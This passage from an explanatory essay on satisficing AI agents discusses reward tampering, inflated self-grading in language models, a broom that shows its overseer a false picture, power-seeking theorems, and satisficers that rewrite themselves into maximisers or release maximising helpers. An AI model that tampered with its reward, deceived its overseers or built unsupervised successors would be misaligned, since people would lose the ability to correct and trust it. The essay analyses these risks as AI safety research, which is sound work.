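In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) replied that people often avoid this trap. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he judged from his mental model of the house that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs themselves rather than about seeing them. A film on television changes what he sees without changing his view of the real world. He proposed that an agent should likewise infer a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, then compute utility from the state of that model. Taping a picture to the lens is one of the broom's own actions, so the model includes it.

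For a goal worth 1 if met and 0 if not, Hibbard's formula sets the utility of a history to the probability, given that history, that the goal is met. A broom built this way maximises its average credence that the goal is met. As long as it updates correctly, that average equals the probability of success, so it gains nothing from extra checks or a delusion box. It would still flood the workshop because it is a maximiser, so it also needs the threshold, applied to the forecast for the cauldron.

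Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples and says he has not proved it for a broad class of agents. The proposal also requires the designer to describe the cauldron before the agent has learned its model of the world. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching for a match.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms of cheating that need different remedies. An agent may tamper with the information that reaches its reward function, as with the tape, or with the function itself. The broom could tamper with the function by changing the 0.95 in its program to 0.05. The remedy, which the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge imagined futures by its current scoring function. A broom that does this gains nothing by lowering its standard.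 An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), similarly concluded that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what the changes will do and judges the results by its current utility function. This also covers the second broom with the built-in credence of 0.99, provided that the current utility function concerns water.

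Everitt and colleagues consider Hibbard's idea of guarding against false information by basing reward on the agent's beliefs. This moves the weak point to the code that reads those beliefs. One version of the broom's program might store 90 percent confidence that the cauldron is full as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might store it as (0.1, 0.9). If the scoring code stays the same, the later version is rewarded for believing the cauldron is empty. An agent that foresees such a change may resist any change to how it models the world, even an improvement. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no incentive to alter its model if it plans as though its current model would guide all its later actions. This requires that the scoring code stay fixed and that the model affect the world only through the agent's actions. The scoring code must also read the beliefs correctly, or the agent may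 exploit its mistakes.

These results concern incentives in idealised agents, and Everitt and colleagues leave building and testing practical algorithms to later work. But the results make the choice among the three programs fairly clear. The 95 percent should apply to a forecast about the cauldron that the broom makes with its present knowledge, and the broom should get no reward for what it later believes.

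### Full when, and for how long?

A forecast needs an exact statement, and "the cauldron is full" is too vague. Arbital's version counts the cauldron as full at 90 percent of capacity and sets a time limit of one o'clock. But "full by one o'clock" could mean full at one o'clock, or full at some moment before then, even if the cauldron tips over at half past twelve.

When the broom may stop depends on whether it must be confident that the cauldron is full now or that it will be full at one o'clock. Suppose that at eleven the broom is 97 percent confident that the cauldron is full, and that a full cauldron has a 10 percent chance of draining before one. Its confidence that the cauldron will be full at one is then about 87 percent (0.97 × 0.90). With a 95 percent threshold, the broom may stop under the "full now" rule but must keep working under the "full at one" rule.

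Mickey may want the cauldron to *stay* full, perhaps until the sorcerer comes home. The longer it has to stay full, the more the broom may have to do to meet the same 95 percent threshold. Suppose the cauldron is full now, and each hour there is a 1 percent chance that someone knocks it over. It stays full for five hours with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, which meets the threshold without any guarding, and for six hours with probability 0.941, which doesn't. Over a week, the probability falls to about 0.18. To raise it to 0.95, the broom has to guard the cauldron well enough to cut the hourly risk to about 0.03 percent, less than a thirtieth of what it was. Bolting the door, keeping everyone out of the workshop, and disarming an apprentice who has an axe would all help.

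If the cauldron must stay full forever, any constant hourly risk of failure, however small, eventually brings the probability of success close to zero. Only plans that keep reducing the risk can then meet the threshold. Whatever percentage is chosen, such an order is not a task in Arbital's sense, because it has no time limit.

The word "stop" is also ambiguous. The broom might stop for good, or only until its credence falls below 0.95 again. In the second case it has to keep watching, and one false "empty" reading straight after it stops would lower its credence from 0.973 to 0.80, so it would start pouring into a full cauldron. A designer who wants the broom to stay stopped should make stopping final and accept that it will miss a later leak.

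### The broom's credence or Mickey's

So far, the confidence in question has been the broom's own. Mickey might prefer that the job count as done when *he* is 95 percent confident, which would protect him from a broom that misjudges how likely it is to be wrong. But if the broom's score depends on his confidence, it has a reason to manipulate what he believes. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate when its reward function uses the same ones, because it needs the information to plan. That reason disappears when the reward function uses different observations. The broom can keep a clear view of the cauldron for itself and show Mickey the picture, without having to forget anything.

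A careful Mickey has some defence against a broom that always reports "full". *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites the priest Friedrich Spee, who wrote in 1631 that the witch-hunters of his day took both a good life and a bad one as proof of guilt. Evidence that would be the same whatever the truth was proves nothing, and this applies to the broom's report too. Suppose Mickey starts out 80 percent confident that the cauldron is full, and thinks the broom is equally likely to report honestly, with 90 percent accuracy, or to say "full" regardless. Its report then raises his confidence only to about 87 percent. To reach 95 percent he would have to look into the cauldron himself, which he can't do while asleep.

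Alternatively, the AI could report its confidence without the report affecting its score. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this separation on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Over 500 rounds of training, each model answered questions and graded its own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the model's reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer.

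The clearest result came from Llama, on one-sentence summaries of news articles. When its own grade set the reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the quality of the summaries, measured by ROUGE, stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, quality was about 0.20. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, so a low score doesn't mean most of the summaries were wrong. Inflated grades did not always come with poor task performance, since Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

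Separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation but didn't end it. On summaries, grades that didn't affect the reward still exceeded measured quality by about 0.55. On arithmetic and sorting film reviews, where right answers are clear, the excess was near zero or negative. The experiment covers only two small models and the simplest form of tampering, writing down a higher number, and it can't show that the models came to believe their grades. It does suggest that an AI can remain overconfident even after its designer removes the reward for overconfidence, especially on jobs where "done" is hard to define.

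## Bostrom's paperclip maker and which acceptable plan gets chosen

Even if the broom's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the threshold rule doesn't specify which plan it should choose from those with at least a 95 percent chance of success. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, raised this problem in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), two years before the Stanford talk. His example was a paperclip factory rather than a cauldron.

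Bostrom imagines an AI that manages production at a factory and is too powerful for anyone to stop. He worries about *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for serving its goal. An order to make as many paperclips as possible could clearly lead to this. Bostrom then considers more modest orders: at least a million paperclips, exactly a million, or any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000. All of them fail for the same reason the broom kept pouring water. Even an AI told to make exactly a million could build more and more computers to check whether it had failed.

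So Bostrom moves the tolerance from the goal to the way the AI chooses a plan. The AI stops searching as soon as it finds a plan that it judges more than 95 percent likely to produce a million paperclips. But nothing guarantees that this will be a plan people would find sensible, such as building a single factory. If the first plan the AI thinks of is the one most likely to succeed, that plan passes, and the AI has no reason to look for another. It then spreads infrastructure across the galaxy as before.

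The most extreme plan is more likely to come up first if plans can be vague. "Do whatever makes a million paperclips most likely" is a very short plan, and it is acceptable whenever any plan is, because no other plan has a higher chance of success. An AI that already knew that factories work could approve it before working out any details.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the extreme plan is to come first, and he allows that there may be better ways to build a satisficer. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter in 2014 for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, admitted that he did not know what to make of the argument. He thought Bostrom seemed to treat the risks as significant however far-fetched the possibilities were, and he found it hard to say what standard of possibility such arguments should meet. The passage is a weak forecast of what a paperclip AI would do. But to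 rebut the claim that the threshold makes the AI safe, Bostrom needs only one catastrophic plan that passes it, unless something else keeps the AI from choosing that plan.

### Three ways to pick a plan

A program has to output one plan, so every satisficer contains a *selector*, a procedure that picks among the acceptable plans, even if its designers never thought about it. Picking the plan most likely to succeed would turn the satisficer back into a maximiser. The other obvious choices are to take the first acceptable plan found, one at random, or the one that requires the least effort from the AI.

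Suppose that the AI has thirty days to get a million paperclips made, and that these three plans are available.

| Plan | Probability of success | Work for the AI | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run its own factory for three weeks | 0.97 | 60 hours | None |
| Forge an order that switches a surgical-needle factory to paperclips | 0.96 | 1 hour | Hospitals run out of needles |
| Seize the other factories in the region | 0.9999 | 5,000 hours | A ruined local economy |

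All three plans are acceptable. If the AI takes the first one it finds, the result depends on the order of its search. Many planning programs save time by examining the most promising candidates first. If "promising" means likely to succeed, the AI examines the seizure first, sees that it passes, and stops. It would have chosen the same plan without a threshold, so Bostrom's coincidence is the normal result of this kind of search.

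Picking at random looks fairer, and with three plans on the list the harmless one has a one in three chance. But the chance depends on how someone writes the list. Suppose the region has ten other factories, and seizing any one or more of them while running its own is enough for the AI to reach 95 percent. There are then

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

different seizures. Together with the forged order and the quiet three weeks, that makes 1,025 acceptable plans, and the AI picks the quiet one less than once in a thousand draws.

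A designer could reverse the odds, without changing the factory or the AI's abilities, by listing the quiet plan separately for each minute at which the machines might start. With nine days to spare, there would be 12,960 such plans, and a random draw would be harmless about 93 percent of the time, unless the seizures were also listed by the minute. Choosing "at random" has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as a separate plan and how much weight each one gets. The quantilizer, a design that offers a guarantee about expected harm, relies on a particular answer to both questions.

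A selector that minimizes the AI's effort would rule out Bostrom's galaxy of infrastructure, which would take enormous effort to build. In the table, however, it picks the forged order, which takes an hour. This selector counts only the AI's own work, which the AI can often reduce by shifting the burden to other people. Here the needle factory does the manufacturing and the hospitals bear the consequences. Skipping safety checks and acting without permission also save effort. Choosing the plan with the least impact on the world would address the damage more directly, but the designers would then need a way to measure impact.

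### Starting from ordinary plans

Most people who needed a million paperclips would think of a paperclip factory long before they thought of conquering the region. An AI that considered plans in roughly that order, and stopped at the first acceptable one, would run a factory for three weeks and never consider conquest. The threshold lets it stop there, whereas a maximiser has to keep searching past the ordinary plans in case another is better.

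How safe such a search is depends on a ratio. Suppose the AI comes up with proposals one at a time. Each has a probability *a* of being acceptable and harmless and a probability *b* of being acceptable and harmful, and the rest fail to reach 95 percent. Then

P(first acceptable plan is harmful) = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.0001, the first acceptable plan is harmful about one time in 2,000. Suppose the factory has burnt down, so that few harmless plans can still reach 95 percent and *a* also falls to 0.0001. The chance of harm rises to one half, even though the AI thinks of harmful plans no more often than before, because it now rejects nearly all the harmless ones. For the search to be safe, harmful plans must be rare and harmless plans that can reach 95 percent must be common, which they may not be on a hard job.

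The reply also assumes that the AI thinks of plans in the order a person would. Bostrom doubts this, because a plan that seems natural to people may not seem natural to a superintelligence. But he was writing before large language models, which learn from human writing and can be expected to begin with human ideas. Thorstad (2026) gives a small example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

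Thorstad uses the exchange to question whether advanced systems would take orders as literally as they do in the stories. The exchange also gives some support to the idea that a system would generate ordinary plans first. But it is a single conversation, and a model that condemns a plan when asked about it might still carry out a similar one during a long job. Further training that rewarded only success could also make the first plans a model generates less like the ones it learned from people.

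Even an ordinary plan like "run the factory" leaves many choices open, such as where to buy the wire, what to do when a machine jams, and whether to give up the machines if the manager wants them for staples. Each of these is a small planning problem that needs its own selector. An AI that began with the right general plan could still forge an order to get its wire.

The order itself could require the AI to act in ordinary ways. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that an AI that could not understand this could not understand "make ten paperclips" either. Such an order would suit the threshold rule well, because seizing the region's factories would no longer count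 as success. But the designers would have to score both the number of paperclips and whether the world is going on as usual, and the second is a far broader test. According to the post's summary, Bostrom's answer is that the AI may know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they programmed.

### Turner's counting argument

In a November 2021 post called *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner, then an AI researcher at Oregon State University, argued that an agent choosing at random among acceptable plans still tends to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gave the full mathematics, extending earlier theorems about maximisers to many other ways of choosing. Their satisficer gives an equal chance to every option whose expected utility reaches the threshold. They use "seek power" to mean moving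 to a position from which the agent can still reach many different outcomes, whereas an agent that has been switched off can reach hardly any.

Their simplest example comes from the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and each is a different goal. Death scores highest in two of them.

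If Pac-Man is a satisficer with a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both qualify. Under two of the six goals, death is worth 0 and he always chooses a fruit. Under the other four, death and one fruit both qualify, and he picks each half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death under two goals and equally likely under four. (According to Turner and Tadepalli's caption, two thirds of the goals strictly favor survival under every rule they tabulate, but by their figures for the satisficer, only one third do.) The same method gives the results for a lower and a higher threshold.

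| Threshold | Outcomes that qualify | Goals that favor survival | Ties | Goals that favor death | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | The best two | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 7 | The best one | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

With a threshold of 7, the satisficer behaves exactly like a maximiser. Lowering the threshold changes the number of goals that guarantee survival, but the average chance of survival over the six goals stays at two thirds. This is because each outcome gets each score equally often, and two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to be alive. Even an agent that sought the lowest score would survive under four of the six goals.

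The satisficer picks an outcome at random and then moves competently towards it. If it moved Pac-Man at random, a ghost would soon catch him. Turner and Tadepalli compare the satisficer's behaviour to driving to a random destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

### Retargetability and "most goals"

The counting works because changing Pac-Man's scores can redirect his choice, a property that Turner and Tadepalli call *retargetability*. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes, and let *p*(*A* | *u*) be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in *A* when its utility function is *u*. In the simplest version of the definition, the agent is retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is one reshuffling of the scores, φ, such that for every *u*

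*p*(*A* | *u*) > *p*(*B* | *u*) implies *p*(*B* | φ*u*) > *p*(*A* | φ*u*)

In the example, *A* contains only death and *B* contains the two fruits. For a maximiser, φ can swap the scores of death and the cherry, which turns any goal that ranks death highest into one that ranks the cherry highest. Different goals remain different after the swap, so each goal that favors death has its own partner that favors the cherry, and at least as many goals favor the cherry as favor death. Swapping death with the apple gives each death-favoring goal a second partner, so at least twice as many goals favor survival as favor death. If Pac-Man ran into the ghost whatever his scores were, he would not be retargetable and this conclusion would not follow.

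"Most goals" here means most of the ways to reshuffle a utility function's scores among the outcomes. If the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many reshufflings favor the larger set as favor the smaller, leaving out ties. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for satisficers with any threshold and any starting utility function. But every reshuffling counts equally, including goals nobody would give a machine, so the theorem doesn't show that most of the orders people actually give would lead a satisficer to seek power.

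The word "copies" matters too, because having more options isn't enough. Suppose Pac-Man has only two gambles available if he goes right, one with a 70 percent chance of the cherry and a 30 percent chance of the apple, and the other with the odds reversed. Let the scores be 10, 9 and 0, and let the threshold be 8. When death is worth 10 or 9, one of the fruits is worth 0, so neither gamble is worth more than 7 and only death qualifies. This happens in four of the six possible assignments of scores, even though the two gambles outnumber the one option of certain death. Real plans are nearly always gambles, so counting the plans isn't enough to apply the theorem to a factory.

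Where its conditions hold, the result covers every way of choosing that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Moving the threshold from 95 percent to 90 or 99 therefore cannot remove the tendency, and neither can another formula that uses the same numbers. A selector escapes the theorem if it takes into account something else about a plan, such as how much the plan disturbs or whether people commonly use it. A search that starts from ordinary plans does this, since it treats two plans differently even when both have a 0.97 chance of success. Turner's post made a similar suggestion about AI systems that imitate people, because an imitator leans towards what people do and changing the utility function cannot easily redirect it.

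### Objections to the count

Thorstad mainly criticises the earlier theorem about maximisers, but he expects many of his objections to apply to the results that built on it, including the 2022 paper. He points out that an agent with power, in the technical sense, is merely well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. An argument that an AI would take control away from people must also show that the AI would accept that outcome to achieve its goals, which the theorem does not do. Thorstad finds money useful for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

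In the original model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so it offers very few options. Thorstad also proposes replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is the better choice under most goals.

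A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could easily remove the danger by giving their machines a big enough Dreamland. Or the defender could object that a sensible agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. That seems the better answer, and Thorstad has some sympathy for it, but it gives up the idea that counting states can predict behaviour. The same problem arose with the random selector in the paperclip factory, where splitting one plan into minutes raised the odds of a harmless choice from less than one in a thousand to 93 percent.

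Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goal it has. If it scores shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut itself down, however many reshufflings of those scores would have kept it running. The number of such reshufflings could still matter if designers often missed their intended goal and landed on something like a random reshuffling of it, because getting a safe goal would then be a matter of luck. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of the argument, and he finds the claim hard to assess. Designers' mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A programmer who means to reward full cauldrons may well forget about the floor, but is much less likely to swap the score for a full cauldron with the score for a burnt-down workshop.

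Turner himself has become one of the sharper critics. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on the theorems about maximisers, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how the post described reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. He argued that reward changes the system's internal settings during training, and that the finished system need not have reward as its goal. In the same note, he judged the paper with Tadepalli more favourably because it had moved away from perfect maximisers and handled rewards more realistically.

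He was harsher the following year in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), where he called both of his papers on the subject "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent proving such theorems. He borrows an example from another essay to show how counting can mislead. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most other sums wrong, so someone who simply counted functions would expect the network to fail on new problems. Yet such networks do learn to add. Training finds some functions far more readily than others, but the count gives them all equal weight. Similarly, a tendency among reshuffled goals is little evidence of which goals training will produce.

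None of these objections is to the proofs themselves. If a program lists its options, scores them by expected utility and picks at random from those that reach 0.95, the theorem applies wherever the conditions about copies hold, with no assumptions about training. Designers therefore have good reason not to build such a program. But nobody has shown that trained language models choose plans this way, so for them the theorem is at most a reason to investigate. Turner still worries about people who turn AI systems into agents and tell them to complete large projects, roughly as the owner of Bostrom's factory did.

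## Armstrong's satisficer that turns itself into a maximiser

An AI that can edit its own program can also plan to change how it chooses plans. The threshold rule accepts such a plan if the altered AI would be at least 95 percent likely to fill the cauldron. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short 2011 post on LessWrong, that turning into a maximiser will generally pass this kind of test. Armstrong was then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his post appeared three years before Bostrom's book.

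Each paperclip adds 1 to the utility of Armstrong's satisficer, and its target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets its target. A maximiser with the same values would keep making paperclips. If its utility stopped rising at ten, it would instead keep counting them to become more certain that it had made ten.

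Armstrong then compares a world that contains a maximiser of some utility *U* with one that contains a satisficer for the same *U*:

E[U | an agent maximises U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U]

The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so the satisficer can't do better in expectation. Suppose the satisficer has a strategy *S* that meets its target. It could instead rewrite itself as a maximiser, which would carry out *S* or something better. Rewriting itself therefore has at least as much expected utility as *S*, so it meets the target too. If *S* is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is also the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concluded that unless designers ban such rewriting with "exceedingly well programmed criteria", people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

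The broom that fills one cauldron is in the same position. Its probability of success is 0.96 if it stays a satisficer and pours carefully, and 0.9999 if it becomes a maximiser and floods the workshop, both above 0.95.

The inequality has exceptions. Armstrong set aside the case in which other agents punish the AI for being a maximiser, and a commenter pointed out that an AI with modest demands might provoke less opposition than one that tried to take over the world. A maximiser that works from rough estimates also tends to pick plans whose chances it has overestimated, so it may do worse than an agent that settles for a familiar plan. These exceptions narrow the argument but don't refute it, because the maximiser only has to reach the target, not do better than the satisficer.

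### Does the satisficer want to change?

The argument so far shows only that the rule permits the change, which is less than the title of Armstrong's post claims. The threshold rule doesn't rank one acceptable plan above another, so a broom that can already pour carefully has no reason either to rewrite itself or to stay as it is. One reader asked why a satisficer with a high enough expected utility would not be satisfied to stay as it was. The reply was that becoming a maximiser would itself meet the target, while staying a satisficer might not, but this answers the question only in cases where staying a satisficer would miss the target.

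A commenter called BruceyB supplied such a case. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she will take the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected winnings are therefore

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

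As a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10, which would bring her expected winnings to exactly 9. This meets her target, which she would miss if she stayed a satisficer, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

BruceyB assumes that Sally must take the 9 paperclips, but the rule would also let her take 10, since both meet her target. The example still works if she chooses between the two prizes at random, because she could then expect only 8.75 paperclips before the toss, which is below her target. But it depends on her target being close to the most she can expect. With a target of 8.5, Sally could remain a satisficer.

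It also depends on her making each decision separately. Suppose the broom's bucket is equally likely to be sound or leaky. With a sound bucket, the broom will settle for the careful pour, which has a 0.96 chance of success. With a leaky one, it will do its best, which has a 0.92 chance. Its overall chance is then 0.94, below the 0.95 target, so it has the same reason as Sally to rewrite itself. But it could also adopt one plan for the whole job, pouring and checking whenever the bucket is sound. That plan succeeds with probability ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.92 = 0.955, without the broom rewriting itself.

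Armstrong agreed with BruceyB that an agent that chooses whole strategies has no need to rewrite itself, but said it would often behave as a maximiser already. Another commenter pointed out that when several strategies meet the target, such an agent can still choose among them by its old tie-breaking rule, so it remains closer to a satisficer. For example, the broom with the doubtful bucket can reach 95 percent without flooding anything. Armstrong still worried that an agent that cannot work out every strategy in advance might become a maximiser as a precaution.

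A longer dispute under the post was about whether Armstrong had built his conclusion into his definitions. A critic argued that a utility function should include everything an agent prefers, including being satisfied. The critic compared an agent that values every extra paperclip but has to stop at nine to a man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law only until he finds a way to exempt himself. If the agent's utility instead levels off once the expected number of paperclips reaches nine, it has nothing to gain by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that this merely describes a maximiser with a bounded utility, and the two agreed that their remaining disagreement was about terminology.

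The critic's description fits the 95 percent rule better, since the broom is indifferent to becoming a maximiser. But indifference offers little protection, because the outcome then depends on whatever procedure picks among acceptable plans.

### A helper that maximises

One reader, who had written about the issue in 2009, saw the danger elsewhere. Building a maximising helper that gathers resources is often a simple and effective way to meet a target. The helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needs.

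This version is stronger than Armstrong's because the AI doesn't need access to its own program or a goal of changing itself. Suppose the broom can carry water all morning, or spend ten minutes writing a program that looks for the surest way to fill a cauldron and acts on it. If the broom takes the acceptable plan that requires the least work, it writes the program. The broom then stops, but the program floods the workshop because it keeps adding water to become more certain that the cauldron is full. The program doesn't have to be a maximiser to be dangerous. Another commenter mentioned a paperclip-making machine that builds copies of itself, which could be extremely dangerous without ranking any plans.

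Arbital compares this to human laziness. A clever enough person who wants to avoid an unreasonable amount of work will eventually build an AI to do the work. Building the AI takes limited effort, so a simple limit on effort would allow it.

In March 2015 Armstrong himself moved towards this broader criticism, writing that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined, rather than that they "want" to become maximisers. He imagined an AI with a target of 0.5 that can press a button to make one paperclip, which is enough. It could turn itself into a maximiser of its own utility and press the button. It could also become a maximiser of something unrelated, because for nearly any goal *v*, a maximiser of either *v* or −*v* would press the button. It could send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or it could become a device that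 only presses buttons. All these plans meet the target. Armstrong observed that designers must deliberately specify what "minimum" means if they want a satisficer to do the minimum required, as people imagine it will.

The cream cheese example also shows that the inequality matters little to this version. Armstrong's first argument relied on the successor having the same goal as the original, but the later one requires only that the button be pressed.

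### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

AI theorists call a way of deciding *reflectively consistent* if an agent that uses it can approve a successor that decides the same way. *Reflective stability* is a stronger property. According to Arbital's article of that name, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it will only build successors, or rewrite itself into versions, that think similarly in that respect.

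Even a harmful goal can be consistent and stable. A paperclip maximiser's goal is stable because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Designers who want an AI to stay moderate need its moderation to be stable. According to Arbital, satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer will approve another satisficer but may also approve a maximiser.

Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, appears to contradict this. He writes that satisficers are not "even reflectively consistent", because in some situations a satisficer will prefer to become a maximiser. The table uses the broom to show where the two claims differ. The doubtful bucket comes from the earlier example, with a broom that makes each decision separately, and the figures for the nearly dry well are invented.

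| Job | Chance of success if it stays a satisficer | Chance if it becomes a maximiser | What the 95 percent rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cauldron | 0.96 | 0.9999 | Both |
| Doubtful bucket | 0.94 | 0.96 | Only the maximiser |
| Nearly dry well | 0.60 | 0.70 | Neither |

Arbital's description fits the ordinary cauldron, where the broom can approve a successor like itself, and Armstrong's fits the doubtful bucket, where it cannot. The two claims conflict only if "consistent" means that a satisficer will approve another satisficer in every situation, in which case Armstrong is right. If the word means that a satisficer can approve another when satisficing is good enough for the job, Arbital is right. On both accounts, satisficing is not stable, and stability is the property that matters for safety.

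Some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) calls a property "reflectively consistent" if an AI wants to keep it and, other things being equal, builds it into every new version of itself. This is close to what Arbital elsewhere calls stability. *Seeking collaborators* uses "reflective consistency" as another name for the *tiling* problem, which asks which properties an agent will preserve when it modifies itself or a successor.

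The result of Everitt and colleagues on harmless self-modification doesn't guarantee that a satisficer will remain one, because it concerns agents that always take the best action. A satisficer can foresee everything the maximiser will do, judge it by its current utility function, and approve. More recently, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched basic results in *Understanding Trust* on properties that survive self-modification, but these too are for agents that maximise expected utility.

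Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect choice. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at every time step and discounts the future, so that a unit of value one step later counts for only γ units now. Its choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. In the worst case, the value it can lose from step *t* onwards through earlier self-modification is

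min(ε / γ^(*t* − 1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε today will also tolerate a change to its program that does no harm until much later, because discounting shrinks the later harm to ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have earned from then on. An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong goal also loses value, but its loss does not grow with time.

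These are worst cases for an agent that can rewrite itself freely while nobody corrects it. The broom has a single deadline and doesn't discount, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The formula still adds to Armstrong's argument, which is only about satisficers that become maximisers, because it shows that an agent that tolerates small shortfalls may also approve changes that make it steadily worse at its original goal.

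### An AI that cannot edit itself

Armstrong's premise that rewriting is easy fits a program with an explicit rule, where changing "take any plan above 0.95" to "take the highest-scoring plan" takes only a few words. A neural network consists of many learned numbers, with no such line to edit. The numbers are easy to copy, but nobody knows how to change them so that the network keeps its abilities but chooses differently. An AI that wanted such a successor would probably have to train one. It would then have the same problem its own makers had in getting a new system to do what they intended, and people would be more likely to notice the attempt.

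This is a good reply to the claim that satisficers will readily rewrite themselves, but a weaker reply to the claim about helpers, since a helper can be an ordinary program. A single line of code can sort a list of plans by probability of success and return the first. The broom could use that line without changing its own rule. Suppose it has chosen the acceptable plan "fetch water, then pour", and calls a small search routine to find the most reliable source of water. The routine returns the millpond. The broom is still a satisficer at the top level, but one step of its plan is now as extreme as a maximiser's.

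Arbital therefore sets conditions for trusting a satisficer to stay mild. All its thinking would have to run on fixed, known algorithms that satisfice and definitely do not maximise. It could not set up any computation in its surroundings, or include any conditional steps in its plans, more complicated than a pocket calculator. A machine that can write software or hire people fails these conditions.

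Readers of Armstrong's later posts proposed denying the AI access to its own source code. One noted that humans are powerful minds that cannot copy or edit themselves. Others replied that the AI might learn about itself by watching how it runs, and that a world able to build one AI would have many tools for building more.

The boundary between editing oneself and building something else may be artificial. A broom that writes better instructions on the workshop wall and follows them the next day, for example, has arguably changed its own program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's study of agents that are part of the world they act on, treats making tools, building successors and learning as forms of the same problem. In each, the current agent must rely on something more capable to pursue its goals. Tětek and colleagues likewise acknowledge that it may be impossible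 to define self-modification for such an agent.

### Banning maximisers

The obvious fix is to forbid the AI to become or create a maximiser, but this ban would have to be a separate condition on plans, with a much stricter standard than 95 percent confidence. If designers made it part of the goal, so that success meant a full cauldron and no new maximiser, the 95 percent threshold would apply to both parts together. The broom might then accept a plan with a 4 percent chance of releasing a maximiser, because a 96 percent chance of success would meet the threshold.

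A ban on maximising is hard to word. If it covered every maximising step, it would rule out finding the shortest of forty routes to the well, and much useful software consists of such steps. A route finder is harmless because it compares only the lengths of routes. The ban should cover programs that search a wide range of actions in the world, but "wide" has no agreed definition.

Armstrong tried to define *subagents*, his term for the broader class of things an AI might delegate to. *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) lists doubtful cases, including a corporation, a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate, an employee, and a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be a work of art or a slow computer. His best attempt at a definition was a reactive intelligence that can plan. If a meteor were heading for Earth, for example, such an intelligence could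 be detected because the meteor would do little damage. But an AI subject to this test can build a helper that avoids reacting in exactly the way the test measures.

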